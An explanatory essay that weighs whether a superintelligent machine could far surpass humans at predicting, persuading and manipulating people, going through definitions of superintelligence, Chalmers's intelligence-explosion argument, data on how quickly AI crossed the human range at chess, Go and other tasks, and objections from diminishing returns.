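# Superintelligence and social skill: could a machine surpass humans at predicting, persuading and manipulating people?

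## What is meant by superintelligence and by social skill

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The usual definitions include social skill, the ability to understand, predict and influence other people, so a superintelligence would have to outdo any diplomat, salesman or confidence trickster at their own work. Most writing on the subject, however, describes superintelligence doing science or engineering, such as designing drugs or building better computers. People dispute whether a machine could reach this level of social skill, partly because they use the same words for different things.

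### The definitions

The idea of superintelligence goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". By this definition, the machine must beat the best person at every intellectual activity. Good did not list the activities, but he singled out the design of machines, because a machine that surpassed people at that could design its own successors. He wrote less about dealings with people, but he expected the machine to need to be very good with ordinary language, at first so that its instructor could teach it quickly and later so that it could teach the instructor. He also thought that people would fear and respect such machines, and perhaps even love them.

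In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people in nearly all areas. He named "social skills" as one of these areas, alongside creativity in science and general wisdom. He excluded companies and the scientific community, partly because they are not intellects and partly because they do many things worse than a single brain does. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. In a short essay, *Superintelligence* (2009), he counted "social intuition" as part of intelligence and listed "persuading and manipulating" among the things at which a superintelligence would be extremely effective. Most writers now use the wording from his 2014 book of the same title: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually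 all domains of interest". This version drops the examples but is still broad enough to cover social skill, since nearly everyone has an interest in influencing other people.

If a superintelligence is by definition better than people at practically everything, then the claim that it would be better at persuasion is true by definition and gives no information about machines. A claim worth arguing about has to describe the machine in some other way. One informal description in wide use is a human-level AI that keeps improving, where "human-level" means performing about as well as a typical capable person across most cognitive tasks. Bostrom already had this version in 1998, when he argued that human-level AIs would help to build better AIs, which would then help to build even better ones.

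The informal version adds a process by which a machine might come to satisfy the formal definition, but leaves open how far and how fast the process goes. Improvement could stall when the machine is only slightly better than the best human performers, or it could be limited to one respect. Bostrom's "weak superintelligence", an intellect with about the same abilities as a human brain that runs much faster, is an example of the second case. In a written conversation, it could think for the equivalent of an hour before each reply. This is a real advantage, but it would understand nothing about the other person that a patient human with an hour to spare could not.

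Authors also differ about how far a superintelligence must surpass people. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reserve the word for an AI that no individual or real-world group of people can compete with in any practically important domain. The essay *The Power of Intelligence* goes further and uses the word for arbitrarily high cognitive ability within the limits of physical law. Two people may therefore agree that a superintelligence would out-persuade humans while one imagines an exceptionally good barrister and the other imagines something with no human counterpart.

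The lower reference point, "human-level" ability, is no better defined. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly avoid the phrase "human-level" because it could reasonably mean several things. They observe that nobody can name the day computers began to play human-level chess, although that day had certainly passed by the time a program could easily beat the world champion.

### Prediction and steering

All these definitions compare an intellect with people rather than describing what it does. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another page of the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by the work it does, as one might define an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster wheel have almost no parts in common, but both are engines because they turn some other form of energy into motion. The work of intelligence, on this view, has two components. Prediction is anticipating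 what one will observe, and steering is choosing actions that bring about a chosen outcome.

Predictions admit of objective scoring, though the scoring rule takes some care. Suppose a negotiator gives a probability of 0.8 that the other side will accept her offer, and suppose she has the odds right. If her score were simply the probability that she had announced for whatever then happened, honesty would earn her 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, and a false claim of certainty would earn 0.8. (Yudkowsky and Soares, who use the same probabilities, give 0.64 for the honest forecast. They omit the second term, which makes no difference to the point.) A score equal to the logarithm of the announced probability removes the reward for overclaiming. Where the true probability is p and the announced one is q, the average score is

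p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q),

and this is highest when q = p. A claim of certainty that turns out wrong costs an infinite penalty. Logarithms have a further convenience: the score for a joint prediction equals the sum of the scores for its parts, so it does not matter whether one treats "she accepts, and she asks for a discount" as one question or as two.

Good predictors who start from the same information tend to converge, because they are predicting the same reality. Agents who are equally good at steering can still aim for different outcomes, as two generals on opposite sides of a war do. Yudkowsky and Soares connect this with a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern in decision theory. Roughly, an agent that pursues some outcomes over others either does so inefficiently or behaves as if it had probabilities for what will happen and a utility function, a numerical measure of how much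 it values each outcome. The theorem puts almost no limit on which outcomes the agent may value. In real minds prediction and steering mix, since predicting well requires planning experiments and deciding what to think about next, which already involves steering.

This account applies to people as well as physical things, since a listener's next objection is an observation and their consent is an outcome. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?* Yudkowsky and Soares answer the complaint that charismatic politicians and pop stars run the world while clever people do not. By intelligence they mean whatever separates humans from mice, including an orator's power to move a crowd to tears. They add that charisma, too, comes from the brain.

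That reply seems right to treat social skill as a kind of cognitive work, which a machine might in principle do. But it does not show that a machine good at one kind of cognitive work will be good at the other. People can be good at one and bad at the other, as the nerds and pop stars in the original complaint illustrate. People also persuade partly through things other than cognitive skill, such as a familiar face, an official position or a record of kept promises. A machine would have to acquire such things or manage without them.

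### The parts of social skill

"Social skill" covers several abilities, and evidence about one may be of little use in judging the others. Selling a used car takes most of them.

The seller first has to work out what the buyer knows, wants and fears. Psychologists call this ability mind-reading, or theory of mind. It is the ordinary capacity to attribute beliefs and desires to other people, including false beliefs, and to expect them to act accordingly. In the terms used above, it is a form of prediction.

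Her next moves are mostly steering. She may bring out the service record and argue that the car is cheap for its age. This is persuasion, which means changing what someone believes or does by giving reasons or appeals that they can inspect and reject. She may instead invent a rival buyer who is due at four o'clock. This is deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief. Deception is one form of manipulation, which is changing what someone believes or does by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. A seller can also manipulate a buyer without lying, by keeping him in the office until he is too tired to think. When the two of them haggle over the price, they are negotiating, or looking for terms that both will accept although their interests partly conflict. A good negotiator uses all the other abilities and also needs to judge when to concede.

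There is no sharp line between persuasion and manipulation. A seller who tells a buyer only true, favourable facts leaves him free to object, but she relies on him not knowing what she left out. This complicates measuring how persuasive an AI is. Experimenters can ask people how strongly they agree with a statement before and after a conversation, but the change in their answers doesn't show whether good reasons or tricks caused it. To find out, someone has to examine the conversation and check its claims.

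### Superhuman at one task

Machines have long exceeded people at particular tasks. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes Bostrom's observation, from his 2014 book, that bats interpret sonar better than people do, calculators outperform people at arithmetic and chess programs beat people at chess. None of these is a superintelligence. The chess program Stockfish, for example, plays chess better than any human but can do nothing else. Human ability is broader. A falcon would drown in the sea and a whale cannot fly, but Yudkowsky and Soares remark in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* that people have travelled faster than falcons and deeper than whales in vehicles they designed themselves.

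A program that could out-argue every human persuader but did nothing else better than people would not be a superintelligence by the definitions above, just as the chess program Stockfish is not one. But a superhuman persuader could hardly be as narrow as a chess program, which needs no knowledge of anything beyond the board. To change a farmer's mind about water rights, for example, a program would need fluent language, some law, some hydrology and an idea of how the farmer makes his living.

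The philosopher Susan Schneider, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel report, calls a machine a "savant system" if it far exceeds people in some respects and falls well below them in others. She puts present chatbots in this class. Chatbots run on large language models, which are AIs trained on large amounts of text to produce text. A savant system that far exceeded people at persuasion would prove that one component of superintelligence is attainable, but it would not show whether the others are.

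How a machine wins also matters. In 1965, Good worried that a chess program might beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap, which he called "a hollow victory". He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back rank to make memorised openings useless. A program that won people over with a single trick, such as flattery, would raise the same concern, and we would want to know how it did with people who had seen the trick before.

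An AI could also surpass the best humans at many difficult tasks but not at persuasion. Yudkowsky and Soares use "smarter-than-human AI" for AI that beats the most competent humans across a wide range of difficult tasks but may still lose to them at a few. This is a weaker category than their superintelligence.

### Does "intelligence" mean one thing?

Critics of Bostrom's 2014 book object that "intelligence" changes its meaning between steps of his argument. Sometimes it means the range of cognitive tasks a system can perform, sometimes a single measurable quantity like IQ, and sometimes success at reaching goals by prediction and planning. This matters for social skill because the claim that intelligence speeds up its own growth requires a quantity that can grow, but a machine with a high value of that quantity, or with a gift for planning, would not necessarily handle people well. Skill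 at social manipulation follows automatically only if intelligence means ability across the whole range of human tasks, because that definition already includes it.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, also object to measuring intelligence on a single scale. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no principled way to weight them, so a system rated 3.56 under one model would get a very different number under another, equally plausible model. They argue that responding to emotional cues, like seeing and grasping objects, plainly takes intelligence but has no evident common measure with solving verbal puzzles. They note that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but say we shouldn't conclude that the models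 are at the human level in general. They expect AI systems to have uneven abilities, and think people will probably keep some advantages for as long as human and machine architectures differ. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart find a similar problem with definitions of human-level AI, which rest on incompatible values and assumptions.

One reply is that a loose concept can still be useful. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* compares intelligence with strength. Arm strength and leg strength are different, but they tend to go together because the muscles are alike and belong to the same body, so age or testosterone affects them all. The comparison is fair, but it depends on a common cause. Anyone who expects a machine's scientific and social abilities to rise together has to explain what would cause both to rise.

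A safer reply is to do without the word. Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that their main claims require no theory of intelligence, and the claim about social skill can likewise be split into claims about single tasks. Each task has a human range, from weak to outstanding performers. One can then say that a machine could score above the top of that range at guessing what a stranger will do next, at changing a voter's mind, or at getting a good price. None of these statements requires a common scale, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept all of them. The drawback is that progress in mathematics no longer counts as evidence of progress in negotiation unless somebody supplies an argument that links them.

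### Three claims

The proposition that a machine which passes the human level would also surpass people socially, and by a wide margin, is therefore best taken as three claims:

1. Minds above the human level are possible.
2. Their advantage over people would include social skill.
3. That advantage would be large.

Claim 1 turns on whether anything makes the human brain a ceiling, and experiments on persuasion have little bearing on it.

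Claim 2 could be false even if claim 1 were true. The article *general intelligence* raises the possibility that a mind could be general but weaker than a human one because it lacks the special equipment that people evolved to run, throw stones "and outwit other minds". A stronger mind might also lack the equipment for outwitting others. The evidence on claim 2 comes from tests of machines against people at social tasks, and from arguments about whether skill at predicting and steering things carries over to people.

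Claim 3 could fail because influencing people may leave little room for greater skill, however capable the machine is. A perfect player of noughts and crosses cannot beat a competent adult, because the game leaves no such room. Chess leaves a great deal, and players can measure a gap in skill by the pieces the stronger player gives up. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, could give most opponents a rook and still win, and that he could give up more pieces against weaker opponents. In persuasion, the equivalent handicap would be a weaker case to argue or a more hostile listener. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a gap so wide that the weaker player cannot identify any of the stronger player's mistakes, and does better to doubt his own analysis when a move looks bad. People who compare the distance between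 a superintelligence and humans to the distance between humans and chimpanzees have a gap of about this size in mind, and they assume that influencing people is more like chess than like noughts and crosses. Whether they are right depends on how predictable people are and how firmly they hold their opinions.

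## Why ability could rise past the human level

Nobody has found a reason why the best human performance should be the best possible. Writers on superintelligence rarely deny claim 1, that minds above the human level are possible. They disagree more about how far and how quickly a machine could surpass that level, and about whether its social skill would rise along with its other abilities.

### Headroom

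Headroom is the distance between the best human performance at a task and the best performance that physical law allows. The usual argument for large headroom starts from the conditions under which the brain evolved. A brain has to run on about 20 watts, because a forager has little food to spare. It has to grow in a skull that can pass through the birth canal. Its signals travel along nerve fibres at no more than about 100 metres a second. A data centre can draw millions of times as much power, fill a large building and send signals much faster through wire and glass.

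According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of a chapter in Bostrom's 2014 book, electronic components could work ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. People could also copy a digital mind easily, edit it without damage and, with some designs, let the copies share memories. These speed differences make it hard to believe that the brain is as good as a thinking machine can get. They don't show how much faster a machine would think, though, because the brain makes up for slow components by running tens of billions of them at once.

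People are also bad at some mental tasks. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky says that multiplying two three-digit numbers without paper takes a person's full concentration and trillions of synapses. He says this is because people evolved to hunt deer, cook them and "cleverly argue that they deserve to receive a larger share of the meat", not to do arithmetic or physics. He suspects that the arguing required most of the intelligence.

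He makes the remark in passing, to explain why Einstein's physics was such a feat. It also suggests that some human abilities have less room for improvement than others. If natural selection most strongly favored skill in dealing with other people, then human social skill should be closer to its limit than human arithmetic is, and a good negotiator should be harder to beat than someone good at arithmetic. The argument from evolutionary neglect therefore works well for arithmetic but not for social skill. The constraints of energy, size and signal speed still apply to social skill, as does the constraint of a single lifetime, since even a busy negotiator learns from only a few thousand negotiations.

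### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which could use this headroom in different ways. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. If it ran a million times faster than a brain, a three-second pause in a conversation would give it the equivalent of about five weeks to plan its next remark. It could rehearse the rest of the conversation many times in that pause, but the rehearsals would rely on its own idea of the other person and would not correct that idea if it was wrong.

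A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it does best at tasks that divide into parts. *Superintelligence 5* uses a search for a fact on the internet as an example of a task that divides poorly. Someone who worked ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Some social tasks, such as canvassing, divide easily. A million copies of a program could talk to a million voters at once, because no conversation has to wait for another. Persuading a single judge does not divide this way, and extra copies would help only by advising the one that speaks.

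A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, whether or not it is faster at the tasks they can do. Bostrom explains the idea by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a certain cognitive capacity with people who lack it. Those who expect a superintelligence to surpass us as we surpass chimpanzees expect an advantage in quality. An advantage in speed or numbers would instead give a machine more of the social skill that people already have, which might be enough to win most arguments.

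Bostrom thinks the distinction between the three forms of superintelligence matters less in the long run. They differ in "direct reach", the tasks they can do immediately, but each could eventually build the other two, so they have the same "indirect reach". A mind that was only faster than ours, for example, could use its centuries of extra thinking time to design a better one.

### Chalmers's argument

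That last step, in which one mind designs a better one, goes back to Good's 1965 paper. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned it into an explicit argument so that opponents could say which premise they reject. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is his term for superintelligence, and he sets the bar very high. An AI++ exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. The argument is:

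1. Unless a defeater intervenes, AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again unless a defeater intervenes.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, on the same condition.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, if no defeater intervenes.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as nuclear war or a decision not to build them.

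Chalmers gives two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, so engineers could in principle emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it too. A critic can reply that evolution needed enormous luck, and Chalmers concedes that the second argument makes only a prima facie case.

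Premise 2 depends on how people first build a human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because parents cannot have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Brain emulation alone is not extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning seems extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Anyone who rejects premise 2 has to hold either that humans happen to be at or near a maximum of intelligence, or that human designers can create intelligence up to their own level and no further. Chalmers finds neither very plausible. Claim 1 depends only on premises 1 and 2.

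Claim 3, that the advantage over people would be large, depends mainly on premise 3. If the first AI+ is somewhat more intelligent than its creators, it should also be better at designing AIs. It can then create a successor that exceeds it by as much again, and the successor can do the same. This argument assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis.

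The result depends heavily on this thesis. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations multiply intelligence a hundredfold. In Chalmers's example of how the thesis might fail, a 10% increase yields only a 5% increase in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. If that pattern continued, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting point. A machine with that gain might be a slightly better barrister than any human, but its advantage would be far smaller than the one people have over mice.

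The argument as stated needs a single scale of intelligence, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel would reject. Chalmers anticipated this objection and showed how to make the argument without one. His version needs two capacities. The first, G, amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more G are better at creating systems with more G. Skill at programming AIs is a candidate. The second, H, is a capacity we care about that rises with G. Social skill can serve as H. Being persuasive doesn't make a machine better at building persuasive machines, so social skill would grow explosively only if it rose with another capacity that grew explosively.

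Chalmers adds that G need only go together with the capacity to create systems that have H, not with H itself. This helps explain what could make scientific and social ability rise together. An AI that was brilliant at engineering but poor at dealing with people could still build a socially skilled successor. To tell which of its designs was more socially skilled, however, it would have to test them on people or on a good imitation of people.

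### From the village idiot to Einstein

If AI does keep improving, a climb of decades from the level of a weak human performer to that of the best one would give people more warning and more time to compete with machines on equal terms. Yudkowsky thinks the distance between those levels is very short. He says people picture a scale of intelligence that runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein because they deal socially only with other people. He draws a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all close to its left end and a long empty stretch to the right. He argues that the idiot and Einstein have the same brain parts with minor differences in tuning, and that a chimpanzee could not tell which was the clever one. When Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, saw this drawing at a conference in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

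Both could be right, because the line has no units. Yudkowsky is measuring differences in brain design. If the line measured contributions to physics, Einstein would be far to the right and the village idiot next to the chimpanzee.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, showed in his 2016 *Superintelligence FAQ* how much the choice of scale matters. He invented two scales, both loosely modelled on IQ, and supposed that AI gains two points a year on either.

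| Level | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| Rat | 10 | 30 |
| Chimpanzee | 30 | 60 |
| Village idiot | 60 | 90 |
| Average human | 100 | 98 |
| Einstein | 200 | 100 |

In both cases AI needs 15 years to get from the chimpanzee to the village idiot. It then needs 70 years to climb the 140 points to Einstein on the first scale, but only 5 years to climb the 10 points on the second. (Alexander's dates for the first scale allow 15 years from rat to chimpanzee, although at two points a year it would take 10. This doesn't affect the climb through the human range.) Alexander preferred the second scale because evolution took some fifty million years to get from the first rat-like animals to chimpanzees and about five million to get from there to humans, while the difference between an average human and Einstein needed no further evolution.

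This is evidence about AI only if the time evolution took is a fair measure of how hard the task is for engineers. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) that it is not. Grace imagines a yard of rocket cars that look almost identical, some of which can do hundreds of miles an hour while others barely crawl because something in them has broken. A mechanic can make a crawling one fast in an afternoon because it already contains nearly all the design work. An inventor whose first home-made car has reached two miles an hour may still be far from building a rocket car. Similarly, a less able person may have the same design as Einstein with more faults in it. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, and natural selection takes time to remove them, so people would differ in ability however hard the design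 was to improve. Grace also observes that a dead person's brain closely resembles a live one, yet AI surpassed the abilities of dead people long ago without then surpassing those of living people.

Her argument removes a reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, but it doesn't show that AI will cross it slowly. We have to look at how long AI has taken in practice to judge that.

### How long AI has taken to cross the human range

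AI Impacts collected such records in 2020, starting each from the date when programs reached the level of a human beginner or an untrained person. The figures below come from its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, its short notice on the computer game StarCraft, and Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (all 2020). ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image classification.

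| Task | Crossing | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 years |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | About 38 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained to trained human | 3 years |

If Yudkowsky's picture is right, machines should take a long time to reach the human range and then pass through it quickly. Progress on ImageNet fits this pattern, since programs took over 14 years to match an untrained person and then 3 to match a trained one. Chess shows the reverse. Programs played like human beginners almost as soon as they could play at all, then took 49 years to surpass the world champion. On the Elo scale, which is used to predict results from differences in rating, humans range from about 800 for a beginner to a record of 2882. Crossing that range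 in 49 years means an average gain of about 42 points a year, enough for each year's program to score about 56% in a match against the previous year's.

The choice of starting point can give a misleading picture of how fast AI progressed at Go. In 2016 Alexander cited the game as a case of rapid progress, because no program had beaten a professional in an even game as late as September 2015, and six months later AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. His account and Grace's figure of more than thirty years are both accurate, because AI spent decades on the lower part of the human range and then passed through the top very quickly.

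Alexander reconsidered after seeing Grace's data. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), he discussed several explanations for why machines can be slow to cross the human range, and one bears on social skill. Perhaps people play chess with mental abilities that evolved for something else. He compares the brain to a powerful gaming computer that a child may use only for the building game Minecraft. If she needs a calculator, she has to build one out of Minecraft blocks, and it will be very slow. The worst human chess players may then be about as bad as possible, so a program enters the human range at once and has a long way to climb. People read faces and take hints with abilities that evolved for the purpose. If this explanation is right, even a socially clumsy person performs well above the minimum, and a machine would need a long time to reach the human range in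 social skill but might cross it quickly. Alexander doubted the explanation because driving also draws on evolved abilities, and he thought self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

Alexander eventually leaned towards a simpler answer, that the human range really is enormous. On another invented scale, a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that took five years to reach the chimpanzee's score would, at the same rate, need another 45 to reach Einstein's. Alexander expected AI to cross the human range slowly in "political acumen", as well as in common sense and scientific planning. But he worried that if evolution produced such a wide range in so little time, intelligence may be like a hydrogen bomb, easy to scale up once the basic design exists.

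Language models have crossed parts of the human range faster than the game-playing programs did. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (2026) places people and models on one scale using scores on technical and scientific tests. An average human scores 0.55, a skilled generalist 1.54, an expert in the relevant field 2.54 and a top performer, such as a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, 4.53. The trend line for the best models passed the average human in December 2022 and the domain expert in May 2025. This took 29 months, compared with decades for chess. The gap between expert and top performer is as large as the gap between average human and expert, so the lab projected that models would take another 29 months to cross it, until October 2027. By this measure the human range is wide, especially at the top, and AI crossed the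 lower part quickly because it was improving fast.

The lab left 8 of its 38 tests out of the scale because they are easy for people and hard for AI. When it put them back, the average human scored higher than the experts. Most of the human groups have only two to four scores each. None of the tests measures persuasion or negotiation.

Other recent results are just as uneven. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2023 and 2026 AI systems passed human expert scores in graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, software engineering and structured medical diagnosis. These are all bounded tasks with clear criteria for success. People remained decisively better at staying reliable over long tasks, dealing with genuinely new problems, learning from few examples and judging how much they know. According to *Technical Performance*,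 a chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI report, Google DeepMind's models went from a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 to a gold-medal score in 2025. Yet the best model tested on reading analog clocks was right 50.6% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

AI has taken anywhere from a few years to half a century to cross the range of human ability, depending on the task and on how fast the field was moving at the time. We have no general rule for predicting how long it would take to cross that range in persuasion. That also depends on how widely human persuaders differ in skill, which only experiments can settle.

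### Self-improvement as a series

The scales above assume a constant rate of progress. Good and his successors expect the rate to rise once AI does part of the work of building better AI. Alexander illustrates this with an AI that starts out making forty breakthroughs a year in its own design, or one every 9.1 days. Each breakthrough speeds up its research, so that the next one takes 10% less time. The first takes 9.1 days, the second 8.2 and the third 7.4. The total time for all of them is

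9.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 9.1 / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 91 days.

An infinite series of this kind has a finite sum because its terms shrink by a constant proportion. The first 22 breakthroughs take about 82 days, the next 22 take about 8, and the 22 after that take less than one. If the AI starts on 1 January, the whole infinite sequence is over early in April. (Alexander has it making a breakthrough every second by the night of 29 March, which is a few days too soon.)

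No real machine can make infinitely many breakthroughs, and Alexander says the cycle would stop at some physical limit. The series shows only that, on these assumptions, nothing slows the process before it reaches that limit.

The most important assumption is that every breakthrough is as easy as the one before. Suppose each instead takes *d* times as much work as the last. The AI still works faster each time, so each breakthrough takes 0.9*d* times as long as the one before. The total time is finite only if 0.9*d* is less than 1, so *d* must be below about 1.11.

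| Each breakthrough is harder by a factor of | The next one takes | All of them together take |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 10% less time | About 91 days |
| 1.05 | 5.5% less time | About 166 days |
| 1.10 | 1% less time | About 2.5 years |
| 1.11 | The same time | No finite total |
| 1.20 | 8% more time | No finite total |

A small change in *d* turns an explosion within months into one that takes years, and a slightly larger change rules out the explosion. At *d* = 1.2, the fiftieth breakthrough takes more than a year. In general, research speeds up when each advance multiplies the AI's working speed by more than it multiplies the difficulty of the next advance, and slows down when it does not.

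Research can make large gains even as it slows down. At *d* = 1.2, the AI in this example would make 45 breakthroughs in its first ten years and end up working about 115 times as fast as when it started. Machines could therefore pass the human level without an explosion, though the slower rise would give people more time to notice and respond.

### Diminishing returns

The economist Robin Hanson has long objected that designers use up the easy improvements first, so a cleverer designer also faces harder problems. In terms of the series, this would mean that *d* is greater than 1 and may well be large enough to cancel the gain in speed. The philosopher David Thorstad develops the objection at length in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). He is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the claim that it would then improve itself very quickly to a level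 several orders of magnitude above us.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The first fish are near the surface and easy to catch, and the later ones are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Crop research shows a similar pattern. Because the difficulty lies in the problems rather than the researchers, Thorstad expects artificial researchers to face it too. In a comment on *Superintelligence 5*, a researcher described the same trend in work on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick. The first measurements needed a few wires on a flake of the material and won a Nobel Prize. Later, a publishable result needed several flawless layers stacked without touching in the wrong places.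 He had done one of the simple experiments himself, and later researchers could not get a new result by repeating it.

Computer chips are the most relevant case because better chips help make AI better. Chip capacity doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but Thorstad cites an economic study that found research productivity fell eighteen-fold over the same period. Capacity doubled about 21 times, so each doubling took roughly 15% more research than the last, which means *d* was about 1.15 per doubling.

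This figure is weaker evidence against self-improvement than it seems, because human engineers did the research and faster chips did not make them think faster. If an AI designed the chips it ran on, its research would accelerate as long as each doubling of capacity made it more than 15% faster at research, which is uncertain. Thorstad points out that the number of transistors in the best circuits grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and that nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. This is a good reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, but linear gains in chess ratings were enough to take programs from beginner level past the world champion.

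Thorstad argues that the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers defended, has almost no support. Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average human and said that a small gap in design capacity made the difference between inventing the computer and inventing nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design what he designed. This second point also matters for social skill, because it is another case where one kind of ability doesn't bring another with it.

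Bostrom makes a stronger assumption than Chalmers. He treats the rate at which intelligence grows as equal to the quality-weighted effort applied to improving it, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each further unit of improvement. In one of his models, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so intelligence heads towards infinity in 18 months. He supports this by supposing, in line with the history of computing, that systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was nowhere near constant, as the eighteen-fold fall in productivity shows. He seems clearly right about this, and the history of chips does not support falling recalcitrance.

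Thorstad's objections mostly concern the size and speed of the advantage. He allows that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only slightly beyond present knowledge. Building an AI somewhat better than the best human negotiator may take only research of that kind. An AI that exceeds us as much as we exceed mice would require a long chain of improvements, and even slight diminishing returns would add up along the way.

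### Bottlenecks

An advance can also fail to speed up research because it speeds up only part of the work. Thorstad points out that if the steps of a process must happen one after another, making nine-tenths of it instantaneous and leaving the remaining tenth unchanged makes the whole process only ten times faster. In AI research, the slow part might include building factories, generating power and waiting for experiments to finish.

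The same limit applies when AI takes over part of the researchers' own work. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly, the other three-quarters would take as long as before, so the whole would go only a third faster. To double the pace, AI would have to do half of the work instantly. The remaining work may also be the hardest to hand over, since original research requires long-term reliability and the ability to handle new problems, and Margondai and colleagues found that people were still ahead in both. But they also report that the length of tasks AI systems complete with a 50% success rate doubled roughly every seven months, so the part that needs people may be shrinking.

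Self-improvement in social skill is slowed by the need to test each new model on people. A developer can test a new chess engine overnight by having it play its predecessor thousands of times, and a computer can check a mathematical proof without human help. But to find out whether a new model is more persuasive than the old one, someone has to let it talk to people and then ask them, perhaps weeks later, what they believe. Many conversations can run at the same time, but each still takes as long as a person needs to read, think and reply. A sufficiently accurate simulation of human listeners would remove the delay, but an AI could build one only if people are predictable enough.

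## The comparison with chimpanzees

Writers who expect a superintelligence to have a large social advantage over people often compare it with the advantage people have over chimpanzees. The two species have a recent common ancestor and similar bodies, but people keep chimpanzees in zoos and chimpanzees cannot do the same to people. If a modest change in the brain could make that much difference, perhaps a further change could do it again. As an argument, the comparison runs:

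1. A modest biological difference gave humans far greater social and strategic ability than chimpanzees.
2. A machine could differ from us by as much as we differ from chimpanzees.
3. The brain produces social skill, as it produces every other cognitive skill.
4. So a machine could exceed our social skill by as much as we exceed that of chimpanzees.

The conclusion is that such an advantage is possible. To show that a self-improving AI would have it, one would also have to show that the AI's improvement would extend to social skill.

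### Professors, nerds and superpowers

Yudkowsky (2006), a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks, later published as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), complains that the word "intelligence" makes people think of a starving professor with an IQ of 160 and a billionaire chief executive with an IQ of 120. The executive may well owe his success to social skills, but these, like charisma, "reside in the brain, not the liver". People who picture a superintelligence as something very good at chess or abstract mathematics therefore forget that it might also be superhumanly persuasive. Yudkowsky adds that picturing Otto von Bismarck, the 19th-century statesman, instead of Einstein would not help, because he thinks the whole range of human intelligence is very narrow.

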